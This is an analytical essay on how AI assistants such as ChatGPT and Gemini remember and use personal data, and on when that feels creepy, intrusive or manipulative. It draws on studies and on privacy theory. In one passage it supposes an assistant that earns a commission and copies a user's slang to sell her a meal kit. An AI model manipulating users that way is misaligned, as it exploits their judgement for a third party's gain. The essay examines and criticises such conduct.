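# When personalization by AI assistants is felt as intrusion or manipulation

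## How AI assistants use what they know about a person

In AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, personalization means adapting answers to one person, using what that person has told the assistant or what it has inferred about them. Until early 2024, ChatGPT started every conversation with no information about its user except any standing instructions they had typed in. It now carries over names, diets, jobs and unfinished projects from one chat to the next, and with permission it can also draw on a user's email. Many people like this, but others find it creepy, and some critics think it gives companies a way to steer people. These reactions often concern different things that an assistant does, and an invented example is the easiest way to tell them apart.

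Dana asks her assistant for a dinner recipe. Over the past few months she has told it her name, mentioned that she is allergic to nuts, and spent one long evening going over a break-up. She also types in slang. The assistant has all of this on file, and it settles on pasta with pesto. It could answer in any of these ways:

- It gives a recipe with sunflower seeds where most cooks would put pine nuts, and makes no comment.
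- It gives the same recipe and adds, "I've left out the pine nuts because of your allergy."
- It opens with "Here's a quick one for tonight, Dana."
- It adds that the recipe makes a single portion, "since you're cooking for one after the break-up."
- It copies her slang: "ok this pesto lowkey slaps, ten mins tops."

The pesto is nut-free every time, but Dana can't always see whether the assistant used what it knows about her. In the answer without comment, the assistant makes implicit use of memory, letting a stored fact shape the reply without mentioning it. That is discreet, but Dana can't tell whether the assistant took her allergy into account or happened to pick a recipe without nuts, and someone with a serious allergy would like to know which. Stating the allergy (explicit use) tells her, and lets her correct the record if it is wrong.

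Using her name doesn't improve the recipe, and neither does copying her slang. Copying slang is a form of mirroring, in which the assistant copies a user's wording, tone, mood or opinions. The reference to her break-up is harder to judge, because a recipe for one may be more useful to her than a recipe for two, but the assistant could have given the smaller quantities without mentioning the break-up. Names, references to past conversations and copied slang are personal cues, which are visible signs that an assistant knows or is adapting to its user. A cue can come with a useful change to the answer, as the stated allergy does, or with no change at all.

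### From an old chat to a new answer

A language model, the program that writes the replies, retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from its context, the text it receives before it answers, which includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever else the surrounding software adds. To give the assistant memory, the software has to extract facts from old chats, store them, and add them to the context when Dana asks about dinner.

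The first version of ChatGPT's memory did this in a very simple way. Willison (2024), a software developer, looked at the instructions ChatGPT received at the start of each conversation and found that OpenAI had added a tool called "bio". The model could send a short note to this tool, and the note would then appear in its context in future conversations. If Dana mentioned her nut allergy in March, the model could save a note about it, and that note would be in its context when she asked about dinner in June. She could read the notes in her settings and delete any of them.

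How the model uses a stored note depends on its training and on the company's instructions. If the allergy and the break-up are both in the context, the model may draw on either, mention either, or ignore both. It may therefore make an unwelcome remark about the break-up simply because nothing prevented it, without anyone having designed the assistant to make such remarks.

Newer systems put more work into choosing what the model sees. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past conversations, writes up what it finds, and later revises it, so that a line about a trip to Singapore in July becomes a line about a trip the user has already taken. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant personal context only if that seems likely to improve its answer to a new question. It may also use what it finds to word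 a web search, for example by including someone's diet in a search for restaurants. In that case the personalization happens before the model starts its reply, and the reply may show no sign of it.

Google's assistant can draw on years of a person's email and photos, but these often amount to many times the roughly one million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Gemini 3 model could take in at once. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls this problem "context packing". When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, the system searches their email for the booking, looks up past restaurant reservations for hints about their taste, and packs a selection of what it finds into the model's context.

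Venkatachary acknowledges that each of these steps can go wrong. The system may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user is a fan, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may fill an itinerary for Australia with coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. An assistant that had access to Dana's old restaurant bookings, but not the chat about her break-up, could easily make that last mistake, and the obvious way to prevent it is to store the break-up. The assistant may therefore need a detail that Dana would hate to see mentioned in order to stay tactful. Deleting every painful detail would stop the assistant from mentioning them, but it could also lead to mistakes like this one, so what to store has to be decided separately from what to mention.

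### What changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024, launched it that April, and extended it to free users in September. Dated updates to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) record that from 10 April 2025, ChatGPT could refer to all of paying subscribers' past conversations as well as saved notes. Free users got a lighter version that June. In June 2026, OpenAI released the memory system built on background synthesis, first to paying subscribers in the United States; free users were to follow in the weeks after.

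Google instead started from the data it already held. On 14 January, Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini could link to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The link is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. Woodward gives the example of a visit to a tyre shop. Gemini suggested tyres for his minivan based on his family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in his photos, and when he reached the counter it read his number plate from another photo. His account already held these details, which people would be unlikely to mention to an assistant in conversation.

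ChatGPT has since also gained connections to bank accounts, credit reports, health records and Apple's iCloud Mail, according to entries from September and October 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The entries also introduce "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and can text their users unprompted. Dots use the same memory in the app and in text messages.

As the systems have grown, it has become harder to see what they hold. In 2024, ChatGPT's saved notes appeared in a list, and from that September it displayed a notice whenever it added one. The 2026 design instead gives people a memory summary that they can correct. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. The summary has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which seems to suit Dana's break-up. Choosing it makes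 future references less likely but doesn't remove the chat in which she described the break-up.

### What ended up in people's memories

The most detailed evidence of what ChatGPT actually saved about people comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them to the study. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of what a company holds about them. The records held 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 users. Dash and colleagues matched each entry to the user's message just before it.

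Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% "unilaterally", as the researchers put it. They found the requests by searching for trigger words, so a user who wrote "from now on, give me metric units" would not count as having asked. Still, users could have initiated half of the entries only if the search missed more than nine in ten of their requests. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got nearly the same result from an audit of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of the entries had no explicit request behind them, even though the search allowed for misspellings and several languages. Their method also depends on trigger phrases, so it probably misses some of the same kinds of requests.

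That is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's descriptions, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, which defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". But OpenAI told users in its original 2024 announcement that they could also let ChatGPT pick up details by itself, and its main help page now describes both. "Unilaterally" is accurate about who started the process, but it does not mean that OpenAI hid the practice or that people objected to the results.

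Dash and colleagues report that 28% of the entries held personal data as the GDPR defines it. Names were the most common kind, followed closely by details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the entries, and its agreement with human annotators was only fair, at 74% in a sample of 100 entries. The GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which on a strict reading would include almost any line about an account holder. The 28% is therefore better understood as the share of entries with plainly identifying or personal details.

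A smaller group, 7% of entries, fell under the law's "special categories", which get stronger protection. Most of these concerned health. Health entries made up only about 4% of all entries, but 35% of participants had health information in memory. Dana's nut allergy would belong here. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user explicitly asked. If Dana had only mentioned her allergy in passing, that rule, applied strictly, would have kept it out of memory, even though it is the fact in the example that she most needs her assistant to have.

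Of the entries ChatGPT had saved, 52% contained psychological information. Some were intimate, such as one recording that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in big career decisions. But the category is broad. Dash and colleagues took it from research on how people understand one another's minds, and it includes "desires", which covers preferences, wishes and goals. A liking for short emails would seem to qualify. Desires appear in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appear in 14%, or about 7% of all entries.

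The paper's headline figure for accuracy is that 84% of memories are grounded in what the user had said, but this is the average share of a memory's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, so one memory can count as support for the next. When each memory is compared only with the message that prompted it, the overlap drops to 47%. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the record. It rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, and found weak or no support for the remaining 9%. Some of that 9% drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others were small leaps, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

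Most people would forgive that error. Entries that are true when ChatGPT writes them but become misleading later may matter more. Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A person who asks about a bad week of sleep can end up with an entry closer to a medical label. Checking for word overlap would not catch this, since the entry may consist entirely of the user's own words.

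These figures describe ChatGPT's memory before its redesign in June 2026. The donated records come from a larger collection that ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), by Karnam, Dash and colleagues. Zaman and Hoque gathered theirs in February 2026. Both teams also counted only the notes that ChatGPT wrote with its "bio" tool, so they left out whatever it had been drawing from past chats since April 2025. The 28% and 52% are therefore not reliable figures for ChatGPT's memory today. The 96% is more reliable, because a background process that needs no requests is unlikely to have raised the share of memories that people ask for.

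### Creepy, intrusive, manipulative

Suppose Dana dislikes the line about her break-up. She might have any of several reasons, and people arguing about personalization often conflate them.

She might mean that it was creepy, that she felt uneasy because she couldn't make out the source, purpose or limits of the assistant's behaviour. Asking the people who receive an answer shows whether it is creepy in this sense. Or she might mean that the assistant broke a privacy norm by using something she had shared on one understanding for a purpose outside it. Her feelings are some evidence of that, but the real test is to compare where the information went with the terms on which she gave it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea under the name contextual integrity. Or she might mean that the assistant manipulated her by bypassing or exploiting her judgement instead of informing it.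 Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, but on any version it depends on how the influence worked, which can't be settled by her unease or the route her data took.

Each complaint can be true when the others are false. For example, ChatGPT may use the name on a person's account when it is relevant, even if the person never gave it in a chat. Some users have complained about ChatGPT using their names, and a first use could understandably startle someone. But this seems no worse than creepy, because Dana typed in her name herself when she signed up, the product already shows it on her screen, and using it does not push her towards one dinner over another.

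A norm can also be broken without the person feeling anything, because they see no sign of it. Until the middle of October 2026, Google stated without exception that it did not show personalized ads based on what people kept in Drive, Gmail or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) points out that the statement now has an exception for people who choose to make that data available to other Google services that support personalized ads. According to *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026), this covers information that people share through Personal Intelligence, the feature Woodward used to find tyres. Google can reply that it published the change, that the connection is optional and that users can undo it. But someone who linked Gmail to Gemini in January to get help planning a holiday did so under the old promise, and nothing in Gemini's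 answers would alert them to the change. Whether this breaks a norm is debatable, but the answer does not depend on whether anyone felt uneasy.

Manipulation may feel pleasant to the person being manipulated. An assistant that earns a commission on meal kits might recommend one to Dana in her own slang because people say yes more readily to something that sounds like a friend. It takes the slang from the message she has just typed and uses nothing from her past, and she may enjoy the tone. If the tone gets her to buy a kit she would have turned down on its merits, a critic could fairly call that manipulation. Without the commission and the sales pitch, the same slang would only be a matter of style.

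Users' reactions to personalization do not show whether it affected their decisions. People may call an answer creepy in a survey even if it did not change what they did, and a cue that nobody minds in an experiment may still influence their choices. A company that removes every visible cue may also end up with calmer users while using their data exactly as before.

### Wanting the service, disliking the file

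People want services that suit them but object to the collection and use of the data those services need, and what they do often differs from what they say about privacy. Researchers call this the personalization-privacy paradox. Dana, for example, wants a recipe that won't put her in hospital. She may dislike the thought of a company holding a file on her health, yet keep telling the assistant about her health because it is convenient. Woodward called the option to connect Google apps "a top user request". Many people probably did ask for it, and some of them may well have objected to the new wording on ads.

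Sharing personal details with an assistant is evidence that people care less about privacy than they say, but only if they know what happens to those details. Zaman and Hoque, drawing on earlier research, note that most users wrongly assume that what they disclose stays inside the chat. If Dana assumed this when she talked about her break-up, her openness shows that she was willing to have that one conversation, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to a lasting record of it.

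## The view that personalization is a service and unease can be fixed

Companies that make assistants, and the people who defend them, take Dana's openness more or less at face value. They think she keeps telling the assistant things because it gives her better dinners, and they see nothing wrong with it remembering what she says. If the line about her break-up upset her, they think either the assistant misjudged the moment or she had no setting to keep it off the subject, and the company can fix both.

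In May 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a full defence of this position, *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, by its president, Daniel Castro. It begins with the annoyance people feel when a device loses their settings or makes them type in the same details again. Castro writes that "the appeal of AI assistants is not simply automation; it is continuity," and he thinks assistants with memory meet the same need that saved passwords did.

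Castro also makes the stronger claim that personalization can increase autonomy, which critics often treat as freedom from influence and data collection. He draws on the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon's point that people have limited time and attention, so a vast choice that they can't sort through does them little good. An assistant that leaves out every recipe with nuts shows Dana fewer options, but she is more likely to end up with a dinner she can eat. Castro calls this "practical autonomy", and adds that people can always ignore a suggestion and look further.

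Castro explains much of the unease as part of what ITIF calls the "privacy panic cycle", in which a new technology sets off predictions of disaster, then people discover what it is good for and most of the fear fades. His best example is RFID, the radio tags now common in contactless cards and toll passes, which activists in the 2000s called "spy chips". For the worries that remain, he wants companies to let people see, change or delete what a service holds about them, or opt out.

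Developers tend to offer the same remedies. When OpenAI announced memory in 2024, it included "new controls" in the title, and Google let people choose whether to link their apps. Venkatachary treated Gemini's misjudged anniversary dinner as the kind of mistake engineers should make less common.

Most people who argue for this view have a stake in it. OpenAI and Google profit when people use their assistants more, and a user whose assistant has stored a lot about her has a reason not to switch to a rival. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan, but its paper doesn't name its funders. Castro cites a trends report from Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, to support the claim that people increasingly expect to be remembered.

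Researchers with less commercial interest have found some of the same demand. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), people with experience of depression who tried a chatbot called Zenny wanted it to ask more questions so that its advice would suit them. One man told it to ask about his hobbies before recommending anything. They also worried about privacy if they used a similar service outside the study. For *Beyond the Hype* (2026), Joy and colleagues interviewed nine men who were early buyers of AI gadgets and subscription assistants, and several complained that the products didn't retain information about them. One imagined an assistant that would notice he hadn't spoken to his uncle in Cuba for a week and offer to add his uncle to the calendar. "I'd pay for that," he said. Other people would find that reminder unnerving, and interviews with nine early buyers can't show how common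 his preference is.

The historical argument is weaker. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. By Castro's own account, they were first used to remember what was in shopping carts but quickly became tools for advertising and behavioural tracking, which is close to what the critics feared. People kept using the web, but they may still have minded the tracking.

### Weighing benefit against cost

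The service view rests on an account of how people decide what to share, which researchers call the privacy calculus. A person weighs the benefit of disclosing something against the harm it might do and how likely that harm seems, and discloses it if the benefit is larger. For Dana, disclosing her allergy is easily worthwhile because it gets her a safe dinner. Disclosing her break-up does little to improve a recipe, but might be worthwhile when she wants advice about it. *Personalization versus Privacy*, an early study of online services, modelled people's use of personalization as this kind of trade-off, and found that trust in the seller also made them more willing to use it.

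If people do reason like this, it makes sense that Castro and the developers expect to be able to fix unease. A better answer raises the benefit, while a delete button or a more trustworthy company lowers the expected harm. But people can only weigh the two if they have a rough idea of what could go wrong and how likely it is. Experiments done long before ChatGPT also suggested that people's choices had little to do with the concerns they expressed.

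In one of the earliest studies, in 2000, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt had people shop online with the help of a human-like 3-D chatbot, which asked many personal questions irrelevant to the purchase. Participants had to sign their agreement to the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. Most still told the bot enough for a revealing profile, as Solove (2021) recounts in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, and for many this sharply contradicted what they had said about privacy.

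Solove traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Norberg, Horne and Horne, although *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015) also credits a use from 2001. Norberg and her co-authors compared how much people intended to disclose with how much they actually disclosed. This comparison is more direct than most later ones, because an intention to withhold information is much closer to the act than a general worry about privacy.

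A survey of more than 400 online consumers from the same period found that the people who most wanted companies to be open about their data were less willing than others to be profiled. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win over uneasy people by showing them their files, since those who care most about seeing the files are the hardest to win over. Karwatzki, Dytynko and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the Personalization–Privacy Paradox*, found the same problem in an experiment with 286 people. Transparency features did not lead participants to disclose more, and personalization attracted only those who had little concern about privacy to begin with.

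### What people asked for

*Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, is the most direct test of the service view with AI assistants. It compares what people say they want with what ChatGPT and Gemini give them. One of the four authors receives some funding from OpenAI, though the results are not favorable to ChatGPT.

In April and May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,200 Americans, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person looked at 20 questions from a set of 60 and ticked the ones for which they would want a personalized answer, which the researchers defined for them as an answer different from what other people might receive.

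"What should I make for dinner tonight?" ranked highest, with 66% wanting personalization. The figure was 63% for a question about how to describe one's strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Two questions about Python code ranked lowest, at 21% each. In general, people wanted more personalization for travel and employment than for technology and law, and more for matters of taste than for matters of fact. This fits Castro's view that people want help where their circumstances affect the answer.

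Even the low figures may be too high. 31% ticked the box for "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", which has the same answer for everyone. They may have wanted the answer in a tone that suited them, but some probably ticked boxes without much thought. The gap between the percentages for dinner and code is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

Two-thirds of the participants saw the questions next to a woman's face, with a name and a short chat history suggesting that the chatbot already knew them well. The version with a White woman called Kate did not significantly raise demand for personalization compared with a plain text interface, and the version with a Black woman called Imani slightly lowered it.

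Few participants wanted a simple rule. When Wang and colleagues asked them to write an instruction for the chatbot, 34 said to always personalize and 7 said to never do so. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalize on work topics, but 9% wanted personalization only for work. Many of the other instructions were too vague for a chatbot to follow. To suit all these people, a company would need either many settings or a good guess about each person, and it would have to collect more data to make that guess.

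### What people got

In the second study, 800 people, half using ChatGPT and half using Gemini, asked 13 standard questions from their own accounts with personalization switched on. They started a new chat for each question and pasted the answers into a survey. Seven of the questions each asked for five recommendations on a topic from the first survey, such as films, haircuts or cuisines.

To measure personalization, the researchers found the five most common recommendations on a topic across all users. They then calculated what share of each person's recommendations fell outside those five, and averaged the shares. If two of Dana's five film recommendations were outside the common list, for example, her score would be 40%. On every topic except cuisines and dating apps, the average was higher than the percentage of people who had said they wanted personalization.

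This measure can count random variation as personalization, because language models often answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant that knew nothing about its users picked five films at random from fifty good ones, each film would reach about one user in ten. Around 90% of a typical person's suggestions would then fall outside the top five, and the assistant would look highly personalized. The researchers could have checked for this by repeatedly putting each question to an account with nothing stored in it and subtracting the variation they found, but they report no such baseline.

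The comparison also mixes two kinds of percentage. The survey gives the share of people who want a tailored answer, while the field study gives the share of recommendations that are unusual. If 56% of people want tailored film suggestions, it doesn't follow that 56% of film suggestions should be unusual. For both reasons, the finding that assistants personalize most topics more than people want is shaky.

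The finding that the assistants personalize too little on food and dating is much firmer, because random variation would raise the scores. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. Four people got Ethiopian, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. Only 14 of the 77 queer ChatGPT users got a dating app aimed at queer people. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

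This is good evidence for the complaint that generic answers fail people. In the first survey, Black respondents were also more worried than White respondents, and women more than men, about getting overly generic answers, although they had just read in the question that the default answer might suit a "mainstream user" unlike many of them. Both groups were more worried about stereotyping as well. To recommend a better dating app, the assistant would have to know or guess a person's sexuality, which many people would rather it didn't.

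Another result looks much worse for the service view. After looking at their memory settings, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would use the feature, but only 26% chose to keep personalization on at the end of the study. For Gemini, which at the time drew on search history, the figures were 92% and 27%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as people changing their minds after seeing personalization at work, whereas Castro's history of fading fears would predict the opposite.

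Part of the drop may come from the wording of the final question, which asked whether people wanted instructions for turning personalization off. Those who declined had to say either that they already knew how and would do it themselves, or that they preferred to keep it on. The researchers had also told everyone to switch it on for the study, so some people were probably restoring their earlier settings. The drop is too large to dismiss, but 26% is probably an underestimate of how many people want the feature.

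### Forty cents for a memory log

The ChatGPT users also had to open their list of saved memories and count the entries. Of the 400, 238 had at least one, and 55% of these had not known that the memory feature existed. The researchers invited the 238 to paste their memories into the survey and offered a random half of them an extra $0.40 to do it. Of those offered the money, 44% shared their memories (53 of 120), compared with 21% of the others (25 of 118). The shared memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and information about friends and their children.

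Wang and colleagues present this as the privacy paradox at work. Sharing did double for only forty cents, which is two minutes' wages at the study's pay rate of $12 an hour. But 56% of people with something to share refused the money. If the payment put nobody off, about 21% would have shared for nothing and another 23% shared because of it.

It is also unclear whether the money made up for lost privacy or for effort. The researchers argue that privacy, not just effort, held people back, because everyone already had the list open. But copying and pasting is still a chore, and forty cents is decent pay for it. The researchers also didn't ask these participants how much they valued privacy in general, so the survey can't show that those who took the money acted against their stated views.

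Some commentators would nonetheless take the result as a measure of how much people value privacy. Solove calls this the "behavior valuation argument". It holds that what people do is a better guide to their values than what they say, and since they give up data for little in return, they must not value privacy much. He quotes the law professor James Cooper, who made the case in a 2017 paper for the foundation of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Castro reasons similarly when he says that people keep adopting and paying for personalized services whatever they tell pollsters.

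The rival explanation is that people can't judge what they are handing over. Dana can read the note about her allergy, but she can't know which companies will hold it in ten years or what they could infer by combining it with other records. Asking the assistant may not help either. ChatGPT told 39% of people who had typed their name into its custom instructions that it didn't know their name.

The forty-cent test is an imperfect example of this ignorance, because participants had the entries in front of them and so knew more about the contents than most users ever do. They also knew that the people asking were researchers who had promised to publish nothing that could identify them. Solove's own position fits the case better. He argues that such experiments record a decision about risk in one setting, which doesn't show how much a person values privacy overall. Someone who trusts a research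 team with her memory log for forty cents may not give it to an insurer at that price.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tried to test directly whether people give up data because the reward tempts them or because they are unsure of the risk. He offered 357 people a Starbucks voucher, worth $7 if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a promotional website and $5 if they didn't. They could choose at once or wait a week and learn more about the website first. People who expect to give in to temptation should want to lock in the $5 voucher, while people who are unsure of the risk should want to wait.

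Cofone charged one group a dollar to wait and another group a dollar to lock in the private voucher early. When neither option cost extra, 53% took the $7 straight away, 22% waited and 25% locked in the private voucher. With the charge, the share who waited fell to 14%, and the share who locked in the voucher fell further, to 10%. He concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, though only 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in their privacy.

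Joy and colleagues came to a related conclusion from their interviews. One man joked that he didn't mind data collection if it got him more targeted ads. They suspect that people like him lacked control more than concern, because the devices gave them no real way to decide what to keep. Someone who can't edit an assistant's memory can only keep sharing or stop, and she looks indifferent if she keeps sharing. This supports Castro's call for better controls, but it undermines his use of past behaviour as evidence that people were content without them.

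## The view that useful personalization can still intrude

Suppose a company does everything Castro asks for. Dana can see, change and delete whatever her assistant has stored, she trusts the company, and a recipe for one is exactly what she needs. She may still think the assistant had no business mentioning her break-up. On the service view, her annoyance is a small drawback to weigh against the usefulness of the recipe. Other people think the assistant really did wrong her, and that the recipe's usefulness doesn't make up for it.

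Contextual integrity is the best-developed version of this view. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* as a benchmark for judging public surveillance and other new uses of information technology. Unlike the privacy calculus, it doesn't treat every disclosure as a loss. On her account, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor hasn't traded privacy for treatment, because information normally moves this way between patients and doctors. Similarly, Dana loses no privacy when her assistant uses her nut allergy to choose a recipe, but she would if information about her moved in a way that broke the norms of the setting it came from, even if the result were useful to her.

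### Five parts of a privacy norm

As Nissenbaum explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), a complete privacy norm specifies five things:

- the sender of the information
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient

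Consent is the most familiar condition for sharing information, but there are many others. People also share information in confidence, because the law requires it, in exchange for the other person's secrets, or for money.

A description that leaves out any of the five parts can hide a change. Nissenbaum argues that on an ordinary street you can see the people who see you, but with a camera you can't. She is replying to people who defend street cameras, who often say that any passer-by could already see what the camera records. The type of information is the same, but a condition that used to apply no longer does. She and Kirsten Martin also ran two large survey experiments and found that people care about all five parts and may interpret a description differently if it leaves some of them out. This is a reason to be wary of polls that ask only whether people mind an AI "using their data".

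On this theory, breaking a norm can be justified. Nissenbaum starts by favouring the established norm, because it usually represents a compromise that many people have settled on. She then asks whether the new practice does better for the people affected, for wider ethical and political values, and for the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves the purposes of medicine, since patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's interests, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials.

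### The break-up at dinner

On the evening Dana went over her break-up, she was the sender and the assistant was the recipient. The information was about a relationship, and its subjects were Dana and her former partner, who had no say in the matter. When the assistant adds its line about cooking for one months later, it uses the same information about the same two people. Only Dana reads the line, and she already knows about the break-up, so her anger is harder for Nissenbaum to explain than it would be if a friend had told other people.

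The purpose and the moment have changed. Dana wanted comfort or advice that night, and now the break-up is part of an answer about pesto. The theory can cover this if we treat "for advice, tonight" as the condition on which she shared it. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) analyse assistants' memory this way in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. They argue that memory makes something a person said once, for one task, available in every later conversation, which changes the condition of transfer even if nothing else changes. Zaman and Hoque object on the same grounds to how ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into lasting traits.

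Another option is to add how the information is used as a sixth part. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged this, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was thinking of company takeovers, in which a buyer can acquire records that the two firms could not lawfully have exchanged. A rule about use also suits Dana's case, because under such a rule information can be misused even if no one new receives it.

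*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pass information to outside tools, already counts it as a privacy violation when an agent uses information for an incompatible purpose, sends it to an inappropriate recipient, or goes beyond what the task requires. For example, an agent may include a postal address when arranging a delivery, but not when requesting product support. This definition is sensible for agents that deal with outsiders, but it seems too strict for remarks that only Dana reads. Suggesting a recipe doesn't require her name, so "Here's a quick one for tonight, Dana" would count as a violation.

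Deciding which purposes are compatible is harder. Patients and doctors have had centuries to work out what is normal between them, but ChatGPT has had a memory only since 2024, and people don't agree on what sort of thing an assistant is. If it is like a friend, remembering the break-up is normal and forgetting it might even seem careless, but if it is more like a waiter, mentioning the break-up would be astonishing.

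Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no obvious predecessor, and she would judge those directly by the interests, values and purposes involved. Dana can reasonably argue on those grounds that if people find that what they say at a low moment can turn up beside a recipe, some of them will stop saying it, and the assistant will give worse advice. But this is a prediction about behaviour, and plenty of people may prefer an assistant that remembers. Contextual integrity is more useful for identifying this disagreement than for resolving it.

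The answer is much clearer when the assistant writes to somebody else. Suppose Dana asks for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the draft explains that she has been living alone since her break-up. The landlord doesn't need to know that. CIMemories, a 2025 test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, checks for such mistakes by varying which personal details are necessary or inappropriate for different recipients. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. That is the worst result, not a typical one, and newer models may do better.

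### One conversation, two recipients

Whatever Dana tells the assistant also reaches the company that runs it. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about disclosing a disability to an assistant. Most were regular users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study found that the company's access explained a good deal about what they were willing to say.

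Six of the 12 participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. One had seen Uber and Lyft drivers cancel after hearing that their passenger was blind, which an assistant wouldn't do. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted because of what the company might do with the data. A participant who had written their disability into an assistant's instructions was later quickly rejected for an internship at the company that makes one of their assistants. They wondered whether someone there had looked at their history, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

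Taheri and colleagues conclude that these people mostly shared the same norms and applied them to different recipients. The sorting is the researchers' interpretation, and 12 interviews can't show how common either attitude is. But the distinction is useful in Dana's case. If she dislikes the line because it was tactless, the company can solve that by training the assistant to leave such things out. But if it upset her by reminding her that a company has a record of that evening, leaving it out would only hide the record from her.

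### Does telling the assistant permit later use?

A defender of the service view can reply that Dana told the assistant about the break-up herself. Nobody tricked her, the terms of service allowed the company to store it, and she could have switched memory off.

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) rejects this kind of argument. Relying on notice and consent means assuming that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it, and she doesn't think clearer privacy policies can fix that. Dana would have had to foresee, in the middle of a bad evening, that the conversation might come up when she wanted pasta. An interviewee in Taheri and colleagues' study made the same objection to a button for choosing which messages an assistant should remember, because it was hard to know when a fact would be relevant: "Can you define when those occur?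 I can't define that."

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio has studied what people expect after they tell someone a secret. In her theory, which Petronio and Child (2020) summarize in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, people think of private information as something they own, with a boundary around it. Telling a friend brings the friend inside the boundary as an "authorized co-owner". The original owner then expects the friend to follow rules about who else may know, how much they may pass on, and how far they may use their own judgement. Petronio calls a breakdown of these rules "turbulence".

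If she is right, telling someone a secret is more like lending it than giving it away, and a formal right of access does little to change this. Petronio and Child describe a study of young women who were on their parents' health insurance. The women understood that their parents, as policyholders, had a right to some of their health information, but they still wanted to control it. Some put off seeing a doctor, paid for treatment that the insurance covered, or lied. Agreeing to an assistant's terms of service may do just as little to change what people think of as theirs.

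People also expect others to follow unstated rules. In another study, adoptees who had reunited with their birth mothers expected the mothers to work out which facts to share and which to keep back. Dana's expectation is similar. She never told the assistant not to bring up the break-up at dinner, because she wouldn't have needed to tell a friend.

EBSCO's *Communication privacy management theory* lists corporations, along with individuals and doctors, as possible co-owners of private information. But co-owners are supposed to negotiate the rules, and Dana can't negotiate with OpenAI. She can only choose from the settings it offers, and "Don't mention this again" only helps after the assistant has mentioned something.

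Petronio's rules mainly cover sharing information with third parties, so they apply more directly to Google's new exception for personalized ads than to a remark that only Dana sees. They also describe what information people believe they own, and people can be wrong. Dana's former partner could also claim to own the story of the break-up, and might not have wanted an AI company to have it.

An assistant doesn't need fresh permission for every use of a stored fact. Someone with a nut allergy would not want to approve the use of that information at each meal. Dana's disclosure permits some later uses, but we can't tell which ones just from the fact that she made it.

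### What makes something creepy

Most research on creepiness starts from the idea that people feel creeped out when they can't tell whether they are in danger. An armed mugger is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because his intent is clear. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, suggest that the feeling evolved to keep people alert when a threat is uncertain. Running away from an odd stranger would be rude, but staying might be dangerous, so people are left uneasy.

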